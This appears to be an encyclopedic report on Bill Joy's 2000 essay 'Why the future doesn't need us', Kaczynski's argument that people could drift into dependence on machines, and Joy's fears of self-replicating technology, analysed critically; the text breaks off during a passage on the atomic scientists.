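# Turn-of-the-millennium fears of machine dependence and self-replicating technology

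## People, texts and terms behind the alarm of 2000

In April 2000 the American technology magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules) could drive humans extinct. He worried most that the products of these technologies might copy themselves, and he proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of work. Newspapers reported the warning at once. Dixon (2000) reports in *Our Technological Future* that six months later Joy was still writing or speaking about it at least once a week.

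Joy's unease had begun in the autumn of 1998, when he read a passage on how people might come to depend on intelligent machines until they could no longer do without them. The passage came from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the serial bomber known as the Unabomber, which was published in September 1995. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had quoted it in a book that Joy saw before publication.

### The manifesto of 1995

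Kaczynski was an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, who came to despise industrial civilisation and resigned. From 1971 he lived in a cabin without electricity or running water outside Lincoln, Montana, according to HISTORY.com's *Unabomber (Ted Kaczynski)* (2018). Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and wounded 23 with bombs, most of which he mailed. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019) also gives these usual figures, but the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) puts the number of wounded at 24.

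The dead were Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer store in Sacramento; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive in New Jersey; and Gilbert Murray, a timber industry lobbyist. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, survived a bomb in 1993 but lost the use of his right hand, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Joy, a friend of Gelernter's, wrote that he could easily have been the next target.

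In April 1995 Kaczynski wrote to the *New York Times* and offered to stop killing if a major publication printed a manuscript he was working on. He sent it out in late June, with a deadline of three months and a threat to kill again if the papers refused. McFadden (1995), in *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand*, reported how the two newspapers decided. The Attorney General, Janet Reno, and the director of the FBI, Louis Freeh, recommended publication, and both publishers agreed, saying that they had no journalistic reason to print the text and were acting only to save lives. On 19 September 1995 the *Washington Post* carried all 35,000 words as a separate section. The *Times* shared the cost but did not print the manifesto, because it could not add such a section to a weekday paper. (Joy's footnote on the matter has both papers publishing it, a slip that the FBI's account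 repeats.)

The manuscript, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), is signed "FC" and written in numbered paragraphs. Kaczynski opened by claiming that the Industrial Revolution had been a disaster for the human race, and he called for a revolution, with or without violence, against the economic and technological basis of society. He gave only a small part of the text to intelligent machines and many pages to other subjects, including the psychology of the political left and a human need for effort and achievement that he called the "power process".

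The FBI had hoped that a reader would recognise the author, and David Kaczynski did. He told investigators about his brother and gave them letters and papers to compare with the manifesto. Agents arrested Theodore Kaczynski at the cabin on 3 April 1996 and found a live bomb there, ready to mail. He pleaded guilty in January 1998, months before Joy came across his argument.

### A book, a hotel bar and an essay

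Ray Kurzweil was an inventor who had built the first machine that read printed text aloud to blind people, and had then developed music synthesizers and speech recognition software. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast that computers would overtake human intelligence and that people would merge with them. As Dembski (2021) summarizes the forecast in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, within about thirty years people would scan their brains, load the result onto computers and live on as programs, while those who declined would become something like pets.

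Kurzweil included a long extract from the manifesto in this hopeful book, under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge". (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s.) He put Kaczynski's name at the end of the extract, over the page, so readers who did not already know the text weighed the argument before learning whose it was. Kurzweil accepted much of Kaczynski's diagnosis but rejected his remedy, a return to life without modern technology. He thought technology's benefits were worth the risk.

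Joy and Kurzweil met in the autumn of 1998 at Lake Tahoe, where both were speaking at Telecosm, a conference that the technology writer George Gilder organised. Joy missed the discussion that Dembski moderated there on Kurzweil's forthcoming book. Afterwards Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and the two panellists resumed their argument. Kurzweil held that technical progress would speed up and that humans would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious.

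Joy had heard such talk before and had considered it science fiction. Now Kurzweil, whose inventions he respected, told him that intelligent robots were a near-term prospect and gave him part of the book in preprint. Kurzweil (2001), in *The 21st Century*, recalled that he had expected the exchange with Searle to cause the greater controversy. Far more people cared about Joy's question of whether the technology was safe than about consciousness.

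Over the following months, Joy handed friends the book, let them read the extract, and watched their faces when they saw who had written it. He also looked for people who knew more than he did, and three of them shaped the essay.

At about the same time, Joy found *Robot*, a book by Hans Moravec, a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's large robotics programme. Moravec expected robots to compete with humans and eventually succeed them, and was untroubled by the prospect. Joy was struck by how far Moravec's forecast supported Kaczynski's, despite Moravec's enthusiasm. Joy also flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer firm Thinking Machines, whose scientific judgment he trusted above anyone else's. Joy was not reassured when Hillis told him that the merger of humans and robots Kurzweil described would come gradually and that people would get used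 to it.

The last influence on Joy was Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which he had read and enjoyed in the 1980s. Drexler popularised the idea of the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that builds products, possibly including copies of itself, by placing atoms or molecules one after another. He promised abundance and cures for most diseases, but also described an accident that nanotechnologists call gray goo, in which self-replicating machines consume the living world. He started the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies. Around 1990, physicists persuaded Joy that none of this would work soon. In the summer of 1999, however, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical. Joy reread Drexler's book and was dismayed at how little he had remembered of the chapter on dangers.

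Joy began writing with Kaczynski's argument about dependence and a newer worry of his own, that these technologies copy themselves and that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse them. He abbreviated the fields to GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. His remedy, which he called relinquishment, was to leave certain technologies undeveloped and not to pursue the knowledge behind them.

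### Why it surprised people, and how they took it

Few people had done more than Joy to build the computer industry. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he led the work on a version of the Unix operating system that became the standard in universities and ran much of the early internet. He helped found Sun Microsystems in 1982, designed processors there and contributed to the programming language Java. He had also co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology. The month the *Wired* essay went on sale, he also had a cheerful cover article about computing in the business magazine *Fortune*.

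*Wired* was as odd a source for the essay as its author, since the magazine had made its name by celebrating the digital future, in a spirit that the journalist Virginia Postrel called "techno-exuberance". In *Joy, to the World*, Postrel called the essay childish and suspected a publicity stunt by the magazine, which had changed owners two years before.

The *New York Times* reported the story on 13 March 2000, as the issue reached the newsstands. Markoff (2000) presented Joy as an unlikely prophet because such warnings had usually come from social critics or scientists outside the mainstream, while almost everyone in the computer industry expected technology's good effects to outweigh the bad. Asked for comment, Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightens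 them, and that they always insist the next generation of inventions is the really different one. Hillis, also asked, said only that Joy was unusual among technologists in trying to look at the whole picture.

Some readers thought Joy's name mattered more than the ideas in his essay. In *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, posted to the nettime mailing list, Cisler (2000) recommended the essay for Joy's credentials and remarked that others had already said the same. That remark is fair, since Joy quoted Kaczynski, Moravec and Drexler at length and claimed no discovery. He also complained in the essay about people who told him his worries were nothing new.

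In early April Joy debated Moravec and others at Stanford University before about 1,000 people who had fought for space in the auditorium. Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) reported that the audience warmed to Joy's call for limits but his fellow scientists remained unconvinced. In an accompanying interview, Joy said he had sent the essay to a few hundred senior people at Sun and received about 25 replies, all supportive. The replies are weak evidence of agreement because most recipients did not answer, and the interviewer suggested to him that Silicon Valley had paid little attention.

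*Wired* gave about ten pages of its July issue to letters from 85 readers. In *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a subscriber to a technology mailing list wrote that he had expected the letters to tear Joy's essay apart and was disappointed that most were favourable. His summary is more believable because it went against his wishes, though the editors of *Wired* chose which letters to print. The novelist Bruce Sterling and the publisher Tim O'Reilly both praised Joy for speaking up. Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy differed mainly over how finely to distinguish forbidden work from permitted work. Among the critics, Davies objected in *Letters to the Editor* that a shortage of computing power was not what held back artificial intelligence, because researchers did not yet understand intelligence well enough to use the machines they had.

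### Two fears, and the words for them

Joy's readers mostly took the essay as one warning. It contains two, and they need different evidence and different remedies.

Kaczynski feared that people would hand decisions to machines step by step, because machines would get better results, until people could not take those decisions back. In this report, this is called the drift argument. It does not require machines to malfunction, turn hostile or copy themselves. Because each step is sensible for whoever takes it, the argument is close to what writers on AI now call structural risk, which arises from incentives and competition among many actors rather than from a single accident or misuse.

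Joy himself feared self-replication, in which a thing makes copies of itself that can make further copies. Bacteria do this, and so do computer viruses. If each copy makes one more in every round, one original becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, about a million after twenty and about a billion after thirty. This is exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Kurzweil stressed that people easily miss it because the numbers stay tiny for a long time and then seem to shoot up suddenly. He also granted that such growth always ends, as it did when rabbits in Australia ran short of resources. A dangerous replicator could still use up or infect a great deal before its growth slowed.

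In these debates, "exponential" describes both the spread of replicators and the improvement of computers. Kurzweil and Joy both applied it to computers, where Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, had held for decades. Joy estimated that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which takes twenty doublings in thirty years. Such rapid improvement gives people more reason to rely on machines, and so adds to the drift toward dependence that Kaczynski described, but it does not make machines copy themselves. A replicator can spread even if it is quite unintelligent.

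The two dangers differ in how they would begin and whether anyone could stop them. One laboratory mistake or one malicious person could release a replicator, and nobody might be able to call it back. Dependence has no single starting point, and people can still switch the machine off but do not dare to, because too much of their life depends on it. A worldwide ban on assemblers would not make a hospital or a bank any less dependent on its software.

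Robots appear in both fears, which is one reason the two are easy to confuse. In the passage Kurzweil quoted, they are the machines to which people surrender their decisions. When Joy discussed robotics in his own words, he moved quickly to a robot that could make improved copies of itself, and from there to a new species.

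## Kaczynski's argument that people would drift into dependence on machines

The passage Kurzweil quoted is only three numbered paragraphs, 172 to 174, near the end of the manifesto. In most of the text Kaczynski, writing as FC, hoped that industrial society would break down, but here he considered what would happen if it survived the next several decades and came to run smoothly. He asked readers to suppose that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. Vast, organised systems of machines would then do all the work, and people would either let the machines make all the decisions without oversight or keep control over them.

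Kaczynski argued that, without oversight, people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they would have no practical choice but to accept whatever the machines decided. He expected the objection that people would never be foolish enough to hand all power to machines, and replied that he was predicting neither that people would hand over power voluntarily nor that machines would seize it deliberately.

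### The steps of the argument

Kaczynski wrote the argument as running prose. It has four premises:

1. Machines become more and more intelligent, until they do everything better than human beings.
2. People let machines make more and more decisions, because machine decisions bring better results.
3. Society grows more complex, until people can no longer intelligently make the decisions that keep it running.
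4. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide.

Kaczynski concluded that the machines would then be "in effective control". His claim was about the choices left to people, so it does not depend on computers wanting to rule.

The first premise is stronger than the argument needs. A bank can hand its lending decisions to a program that can do nothing else, as long as the program is, or appears to be, better at lending than the bank's staff. Someone who doubts that machines will ever match people at everything can still accept that people could drift into depending on them for particular tasks.

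The second premise doesn't specify who benefits from the better results. A firm may profit from delegating a decision to a machine even if its customers gain nothing. Even when everyone gains from each decision, the decisions together may leave them worse off, and Kaczynski relied on this possibility throughout the manifesto. In paragraph 128, he wrote that it would have been absurd to resist the telephone. Yet he thought that such advances had together put the average man's fate in the hands of politicians, executives and distant technicians whom he could not influence.

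Kaczynski hedged the conclusion more than his reputation suggests. He wrote that people "might easily" drift into dependence, and that a stage "may" come at which they can no longer decide for themselves. This is a fairly modest claim about what could happen, and it would need much more support as a forecast.

Patients depend on good surgeons without feeling that they have lost anything, so it isn't obvious why depending on machines would be bad if they really do decide better. Kaczynski gave two reasons. The first was that nobody can guess how such machines would behave, so humanity would be at their mercy. The second was his psychological claim that even a well-run life under machines would frustrate the "power process" and so harm people. A reader can accept the first reason without accepting the second.

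### Thirty-five small delegations

An invented example shows how the premises fit together. Suppose a country produces 100 units of goods a year and hands 35 kinds of decision to machines, one after another, with each delegation raising output by 2%. Output reaches about 122 units after ten delegations, 149 after twenty and 200 after all 35. Undoing any one delegation would lower output by a little under 2%, so no single step looks binding, but undoing all of them would cut output in half.

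That would be a disaster, but the arithmetic alone does not establish the fourth premise. The country once lived on 100 units, and if nothing else had changed it could do so again. Turning off the machines becomes suicidal only if something else has changed. The population may have doubled along with output, so that 100 units now have to feed twice as many people. Or people may have forgotten how to do the work, so that the old methods now yield only 50 units, a quarter of what everyone has become used to. Kaczynski's third premise describes an extreme case of lost ability, in which society has become so complex that no human method of running it ever existed. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether people lose the means of going back, because the machines' better results explain only why people start delegating.

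The argument can also fail at this point, because people might keep their skills. Suppose that training staff and maintaining the old equipment uses up a quarter of each gain, so each delegation adds 1.5% instead of 2%. After 35 delegations the country produces about 168 units, 16% less than it could have. But it can still switch the machines off and live roughly as it did at the start, as long as its population and commitments have not outgrown 100 units.

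Kaczynski pictured people turning off all the machines at once, but a country might instead take back a few decisions each year and retrain people as it went, unless the machines' tasks had become so intertwined that none could be removed alone. He conceded in paragraph 129 that people can give up an invention when a more advanced one replaces it. So a society that could not live without machines might still be able to replace a particular machine or change its instructions. Similarly, the residents of a town depend completely on its waterworks but still control it, because they can tell when the water is bad and can dismiss the manager.

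They can do this only if they can judge the results, so it matters whether machines can explain their decisions. Checking a decision is often easier than making it. Someone who could never draw up a national railway timetable can still check that it does not put two trains on the same stretch of track at the same time. If machines gave reasons that people could check in this way, Kaczynski's conclusion might be false even if his third premise were true, because people who could not make the decisions could still refuse the bad ones. But the explanations would have to be accurate, and people would have to spend time checking them. If they gave the checking to another machine because it checked better, they would start to drift into dependence on that machine.

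### How a convenience becomes compulsory

Kaczynski argued that useful inventions in general, not just computers, tend to become compulsory. An invention that people can take or leave at first, he wrote, "does not necessarily remain optional". His main example, in paragraph 127 of the manifesto, was the car. A man on foot used to go where he pleased, at his own pace, without traffic regulations. The first cars took none of this freedom away, and they let their owners travel faster and farther. As cars multiplied, they brought licences, driving tests, insurance, monthly payments and traffic laws. Cities then spread out until most people no longer lived within walking distance of their jobs and shops. They had to drive or use public transport, which he considered even less free. Even people on foot now had to wait at traffic lights designed mainly for cars.

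The car became hard to give up because other people's choices had changed where everything was, not because its workings were too complex to understand. This is a second way the fourth premise could come true, and it does not depend on the third. People could understand every decision a machine made and still have to use it if employers, banks and public offices came to deal only with its users.

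Kaczynski gave several reasons why nobody would stop such a process. New technologies arrive in so many areas that people who try to resist each one become exhausted. He thought reformers, who work to prevent a loss, are less motivated than people working for a reward, and that they relax after a victory while scientists keep working. An invention also remains available after the laws and customs that restrain it have changed. He pointed to environmental legislation, which had seemed secure a few years earlier and was weakening as the political mood shifted.

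He also compared technology to a powerful man who keeps demanding his weaker neighbour's land. Each time the neighbour refuses, the powerful man settles for half of what he asked, and in the end he owns everything. The comparison does not suit the drift argument, because the powerful man knows what he wants and Kaczynski had denied that the machines need to want anything. The car is a better example, though it also weakens his argument. Kaczynski listed driving tests and traffic laws among the losses of freedom, but they are also rules that people imposed on the use of a machine. They have lasted for generations, which is evidence that a society can depend on a technology and still regulate it.

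### If a few people keep control

In paragraph 174, Kaczynski considered the possibility that people would keep control of the machines. The average man might still control his own car and personal computer, but a tiny elite would control large systems of machines. Kaczynski thought this was already true in 1995, but he expected better techniques to give the elite more control over everyone else. The elite would also no longer need other people, because machines would do all the work.

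The outcome would depend on the elite's character. A ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity. A humane one might use propaganda, or psychological or biological methods, to lower the birth rate until the rest died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might provide for everyone's physical needs, give each person a wholesome hobby and send the dissatisfied for treatment. Kaczynski thought that people would then have so little purpose that they would have to be engineered not to need it. They might be happy, he wrote, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

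This argument differs from the one about drift because particular people make the decisions and can be blamed for them. It assumes that ordinary people are safe only while somebody needs their work. Workers who can strike have a power that superfluous people lack, but Kaczynski left out votes, courts and property rights, which today protect many people who do no paid work. He would probably have replied that such protections never last, as he said of laws and institutions in general.

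It is also unclear how long the elite could stay in charge. If the decisions that keep society running become too complex for humans, they would be too complex for the elite as well, and the elite would then control the machines in name only. Kaczynski did not address this in 1995.

Kaczynski also considered what would happen if artificial intelligence failed. He thought machines would still take over the simpler tasks, leaving a growing surplus of less able workers, while everyone else would need more and more training and become increasingly docile. Or machines might do all the important work while people kept busy shining one another's shoes and driving one another around in taxis, which he called a contemptible way for the human race to end up. He admitted that other outcomes were possible but said he could imagine no plausible future that was better.

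### Jacques Ellul and other sources

Kaczynski took most of his ideas about technology from other writers. For *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) examined copies of the journals, notes and drafts that the FBI took from Kaczynski's cabin, along with decades of his letters from prison. Fleming mainly wanted to determine whether Kaczynski was an environmentalist, and concluded that his motives were anti-technological. According to Fleming, Kaczynski based his critique of technology mainly on the work of the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose books on technology, propaganda and revolution he knew before he wrote the manifesto. He took the idea of the power process from the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman.

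Ellul wrote about what he called technique. His definition, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Society*, covers all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have arrived at rationally and that are the most efficient of their time. It therefore includes politics and human relations as well as machinery. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul compared technical progress to counting, in which one can always add another 1. He wrote that within a single civilisation nobody ever questions this progress, and that it stops or reverses only when a whole society collapses.

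In paragraph 129 of the manifesto, Kaczynski made a very similar claim, that technology can never take a step back unless the entire technological system is overthrown. Ellul was more careful in claiming unlimited progress only for techniques taken together, because any single one may meet a barrier, as aircraft did at the speed of sound. Kaczynski applied his one-way rule to individual inventions as well, and in paragraph 173 he extended it to machines that make decisions.

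Winner had written about drift before Kaczynski did. His *Autonomous Technology*, a 1970s study of the idea that technology has escaped human control, has a section on "technological drift" whose subtitle links drift to uncertainty and lack of intention.

### Competition and the cost of holding back

In the invented example, a country could keep the ability to go back by giving up 16% of its output. Kaczynski (2020), in *Anti-Tech Revolution*, argued in effect that competition would stop anyone from making such a sacrifice. He wrote the book in prison and first published it in 2016. Its second chapter is about self-propagating systems, his term for anything that tends to promote its own survival and growth. Examples include animals, beehives, nations, corporations, churches and political parties. The systems best suited to survive and spread will tend to do so, whether or not anyone intends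 it.

Kaczynski gave the example of a forest divided among small rival kingdoms. Kingdoms that clear more land can grow more food, support more people and raise larger armies, so they destroy any neighbour that spares its trees out of concern for the future. Soon only reckless kingdoms are left, and they all collapse when the forest is gone. He concluded that, in the short term, natural selection favours systems that pursue immediate advantage with little regard for later consequences.

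He also argued that systems within a larger system tend to become unable to survive without it. While the larger system is stable, those that make full use of it do better than those that "waste" resources on preparing for its failure. A country that kept its old skills and so produced 168 units would face a rival producing 200, and might not survive long enough to benefit from its caution. A firm that stopped after the tenth delegation, with 122 units, would be in a much worse position. In the manifesto, he had argued that people drift into dependence because machines give better results, and the later book adds a second reason, that those who refuse tend to disappear.

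Kaczynski revised two other parts of the old argument. He no longer assumed that machines must do everything better than people to make people superfluous. They need only be better at the technical decisions that help the dominant organisations survive in the short term, he wrote, and need not understand art or hold a conversation. He also dropped the assumption that an elite would be safe. In his view, governments and companies look after the old and the disabled because they still need the majority, who feel compassion and expect to grow old themselves. Once nobody was useful, he argued, these organisations would benefit from dropping everyone, including the elite, because people take far more resources to maintain than machines.

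He also changed his mind about the outcome. In the manifesto's scenario, the system survives and runs smoothly under machine control, but in the book, reckless competition among a few global powers in a tightly connected world destroys the whole system and perhaps most complex life.

Kaczynski admitted that he could not prove his propositions and that he was taking a risk by advancing them in this chapter. His best historical case for the forest kingdoms was the ancient Maya, and he thought it unlikely that competition alone had brought them down. His kingdoms also have no means of making and enforcing an agreement. He replied that the great powers had failed to agree on abolishing nuclear weapons or limiting carbon dioxide, which shows that such agreements are difficult but not that they are impossible. He expected only dozens, or perhaps hundreds, of organisations to be powerful enough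 to compete for world dominance, and he said that selection works poorly among so few. If so, it cannot reliably eliminate the cautious ones either. The argument is more convincing for ordinary firms, which are numerous and fail often.

### Moen's objections

The philosopher Ole Martin Moen, in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, reconstructed Kaczynski's theory from the manifesto and the later book. Moen first objected that Kaczynski counted only technology's harms. Before the Industrial Revolution, Moen wrote, every country had a standard of living comparable to that of sub-Saharan Africa today, and average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. He credited these gains to fertilisers, sewers, clean water, antibiotics and vaccines, and added that reading glasses, painkillers and pianos have enriched billions of lives.

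Kaczynski may have left out these benefits because everyone knows about them, but Moen suspected that he held an unstated ethical theory in which they hardly count. The best evidence is a passage in which Kaczynski conceded that "primitive man" was powerless against disease, but wrote that primitive man could accept the risk stoically. Moen asked why people in industrial societies could not be equally stoical about their own troubles. Kaczynski's only answer was that disease is part of the nature of things and nobody's fault, whereas technology imposes its harms on people. Moen replied that this might matter for deciding whom to blame, but Kaczynski was comparing how well people live, and a hopeless situation is just as bad for them whatever caused it.

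This double standard explains much of the manifesto. Kaczynski worried that power stations might fail but not that rain might fail, and he resented bureaucracies but not oppressive tribes. He admitted that anyone may legally leave society and live in the wild, as he had done himself, but dismissed this freedom as worthless because society had granted it. Moen observed that industrial society can never be judged favorably on such terms. Kaczynski neither stated these standards openly nor argued for them, and the many factual claims in his writing make them easy to miss.

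Moen then weighed benefits and harms evenly and found that two of the worries remained. The first is that people cannot control what they cannot foresee, and nobody could have known that the printing press would trigger the Reformation or that splitting the atom would lead to the bomb. The second is a coordination problem. Even with perfect foresight, each group has reason to adopt a new technology before anyone can regulate it properly, because otherwise a rival will adopt it and gain the advantage.

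*The Unabomber's Ethics* discusses similar worries held by Joy and by two philosophers who favour using technology to enhance human beings, Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu. Bostrom feared that an arms race would produce powerful artificial intelligence before anyone knew how to handle it. Savulescu argued that people evolved for life in small tribes and lack the moral psychology for the powers they now have. Both also think technology could bring about a very good future, and they recommend stronger institutions, closer international cooperation and research on the gravest risks. Savulescu would add more surveillance, and social or biological methods of making people more cooperative. Kaczynski saw only two possible futures for a technological society, extinction or something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which people live as contented domestic animals. Moen noted that Kaczynski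 gave no argument for this and that it fits badly with his own claim that no society can predict its development for long.

These objections weaken the drift argument less than they weaken Kaczynski's philosophy as a whole. None of the four premises depends on ignoring the benefits of technology, and the second even assumes that machines will bring better results. Kaczynski applies the double standard later, when he judges that a life of dependence would be so bad that any alternative is preferable. Moen's point about prediction does count against the drift argument if it is read as a confident forecast, but hardly against the cautious wording of paragraph 173.

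### Why revolution does not follow

Kaczynski's call for revolution comes from other parts of the manifesto, mainly paragraphs 140 to 142 and those from 180 onwards. To justify it, he had to show that no reform could halt the drift, that people would be better off after a collapse than in a state of dependence, and that revolutionaries could bring the collapse about. The drift argument supports none of these claims. If anything, it counts against revolution, because if turning off the machines would amount to suicide, so would a revolution that turned them off.

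FC answered that the larger the system grows, the worse its breakdown will be, so it had better break down soon. This reply is consistent, but it is convincing only to someone who already believes that a breakdown is the only way out. It also requires giving little weight to what people would lose, which Kaczynski did through the double standard that Moen identified. He admitted that a breakdown would be very painful, but held that suffering and even death were preferable to a long life without purpose.

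The plan also conflicts with his own theory of competition. Any country that kept its technology would gain an advantage over those that gave it up, so the revolution would have to succeed everywhere at about the same time. In the manifesto he granted that the revolution might instead leave dictators in control of the system, and called this a risk worth taking. Moen added that, to make the change permanent, the revolutionaries would presumably have to burn every advanced library and imprison, brainwash or kill everyone with an advanced scientific education. Kaczynski also expected them to use modern technology to win and then give it up, which is surprising given how cynical he was about power.

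Ellul shared much of Kaczynski's diagnosis without accepting his remedy. Kaczynski corresponded with him, as Stephen Hayward recalls in an essay excerpted in Mosaic's *The Unabomber Technology Nihilism and a World Without Moral Order* (2023), but Ellul never became an anti-technology radical. Others followed Kaczynski into violence. In a passage that UnHerd quotes, Fleming describes a Mexican group that began sending bombs to scientists in April 2011 and that, with its offshoots, has since claimed attacks in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Greece.

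Someone who finds the four premises plausible could respond more mildly, such as by paying to keep human skills alive, delegating only tasks that people can take back, and insisting on explanations that people can check. Competition may make all of these expensive, but none requires destroying factories. Joy, who called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, could therefore see merit in his reasoning without accepting his remedy.

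## Bill Joy's case that self-replication and open knowledge make a new danger

The *Wired* essay grew out of a brief talk that Joy gave on 2 October 1999 at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which had just elected him. The Academy printed the talk as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). In the longer essay, Joy moves between his childhood, *Star Trek*, his grandmother's career as a nurse and the ethics of the Dalai Lama, so readers have to piece the argument together.

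### What Joy kept from Kaczynski

Joy quoted Kaczynski's passage on dependence at length and reluctantly admitted that he saw some merit in it. He read it as a description of unintended consequences, a familiar problem with technology. He pointed out that dangerous bacteria had become resistant to overused antibiotics, and that malarial mosquitoes had become resistant to the DDT meant to wipe them out. Joy thought such surprises happened because the systems involved are complex. Their many parts affect one another, so a change in one part spreads in ways that are hard to predict.

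This reading leaves out the core of the drift argument, which is that people would be unable to go back, whereas an unintended consequence may be easy to reverse once somebody notices it. After the quotation, Joy hardly discussed whether machines would make better decisions than people, or whether people would lose the ability to make their own. He kept the idea that steps that each looked reasonable can lead to a disaster nobody wanted.

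The harm from antibiotic resistance grows because bacteria reproduce, and the same is true of the mosquitoes. Kaczynski's passage describes no harm that grows this way. Joy's first examples of unintended consequences were already examples of self-replication, though he did not point this out.

He then remembered *The White Plague*, a novel by Frank Herbert in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, makes and spreads a contagious disease. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. From this point, the essay treats Kaczynski more as an example of the kind of person Joy feared than as the author of an argument. Kaczynski killed three people in 17 years of building bombs, but someone as angry and able might have killed millions with a disease that spread by itself.

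### From bombs to replicators

Joy compared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear weapon required, at least for a time, raw materials that were almost impossible to get and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons also tended to require large programmes. Governments did most of this work in their own laboratories, for military purposes, whereas companies competing for profit did most of the work on the new technologies. Joy thought an individual or a small group could use these technologies for harm with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large facilities. He called this knowledge-enabled mass destruction.

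Self-replication makes such a small effort so dangerous. A bomb "is blown up only once", Joy wrote, but one robot can become many. A bomber needs roughly a thousand times as many bombs to do a thousand times as much damage, while someone releasing a replicator has to make only one that works, because it then copies itself. Joy had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where programs can also copy themselves out of control, but the worst result there was a disabled machine or network. He feared the same process in the physical world. He also cited a report in *Nature* by the biologist Stuart Kauffman on a chain of 32 amino acids that could promote its own synthesis, and wondered whether replication was more widespread than anyone thought, and so harder to control.

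Joy worried about accidents as well as malice. After a career spent trying to make software reliable, he believed that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. People who cannot write dependable software may also take a long time to build an intelligent robot, but a replicator can do harm even if it works badly.

The phrase "knowledge alone" goes too far, because somebody must still make the first copy. To fill this gap, Joy assumed in an April 2000 conversation with Salon that personal computers a million times as powerful would let people manufacture whatever they could design. But a faster computer helps only with the design. Making the object takes some other cheap device, and the three technologies differ greatly in how close they are to having one. Genetic engineers have the living cell, which copies the genes they put into it. Nanotechnologists would need an assembler,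 which nobody had built. A robot that copied itself would need mines, smelters and chip factories, the kind of large facilities Joy said would be unnecessary, or machines that could replace them. His argument is therefore strongest for engineered diseases and weakest for robots, although talk of robots had first alarmed him.

Cheap access increases the number of people who might do harm. If one person in ten million would use a weapon that could destroy civilisation in any year that he had access to it, a thousand people with access would use it once in 10,000 years on average, and 100 million would use it ten times a year. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every attempt succeeds, but it shows why Joy told Salon that he was not worried about companies. He said that many companies with dangerous laboratories would be difficult to manage, but that giving such power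 to every person in the world was unacceptable.

In the same interview, Joy counted at least seven reasons these technologies would be harder to regulate than nuclear ones. Besides replication, commercial development and cheap tools, he named the speed of progress, the blurring of the line between machines and living things, the difficulty of foreseeing anything specific, and irreversibility. He said that even a nuclear war that blew up the cities would not end all life, but that nobody could call back something deadly once it was released into the environment.

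### Whether the new fear supports the old one

Kaczynski feared that power would concentrate in the machines or in a tiny elite that controlled them, while Joy feared that it would spread until any disturbed person could destroy everyone. These fears call for conflicting precautions. Joy told Salon that society would have to restrict what individuals did, what they knew or what tools they could get. He even considered unpublished patents, which would let a company own its knowledge of a virus without everyone learning it, though he worried that enforcing a secret patent would be Kafkaesque. Such rules would leave dangerous knowledge with a few firms and governments, moving society slightly closer to the elite control Kaczynski feared.

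As a danger, then, runaway replication replaces dependence, since either could happen without the other.

Joy's explanation of why nobody would prevent the disaster also involves drift. In each of the three fields, he wrote, "small, individually sensible advances" add up to great power and therefore to great danger. He blamed the financial incentives and competitive pressures of global capitalism, and thought that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Whereas Kaczynski described people who stop making decisions because machines make better ones, Joy described scientists and companies who each decide only on the next step, so that nobody ever decides where research as a whole should go.

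That comes close to Kaczynski's later reasoning about rivals who would lose by holding back, but Joy was more hopeful. He told Salon that people had designed their constitutions and economies deliberately, and that most Western societies had chosen to pay for a social safety net although business would be more efficient without one. If he was right, competition does not determine everything a society does. But the example only partly supports his hope, because a country can run a safety net even if its neighbours have none, whereas restraint over replicators fails as soon as one laboratory breaks it.

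Joy also thought that the breakthrough to wild self-replication could come suddenly, with far less warning than a slow drift would give. Proving the atomic bomb had required a large, hard final step, but these fields might have no such step. He compared the possible surprise to the news that scientists had cloned a mammal.

### The lesson of the atomic scientists

Much of Joy's case for taking the danger seriously comes from the history of the atomic bomb. As Joy told it, J. Robert Oppenheimer led the work at Los Alamos because he feared that Hitler might get the bomb. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists felt that perhaps they should stop. Oppenheimer argued for going on, so that the United Nations, which governments were about to found, would know that such weapons existed. Joy found this reason strange and thought momentum a likelier one, since the first test was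 nearly ready. The physicists had also worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and they went ahead. (Edward Teller, whose calculation had raised the alarm, said that he was later able to dismiss the possibility entirely.)

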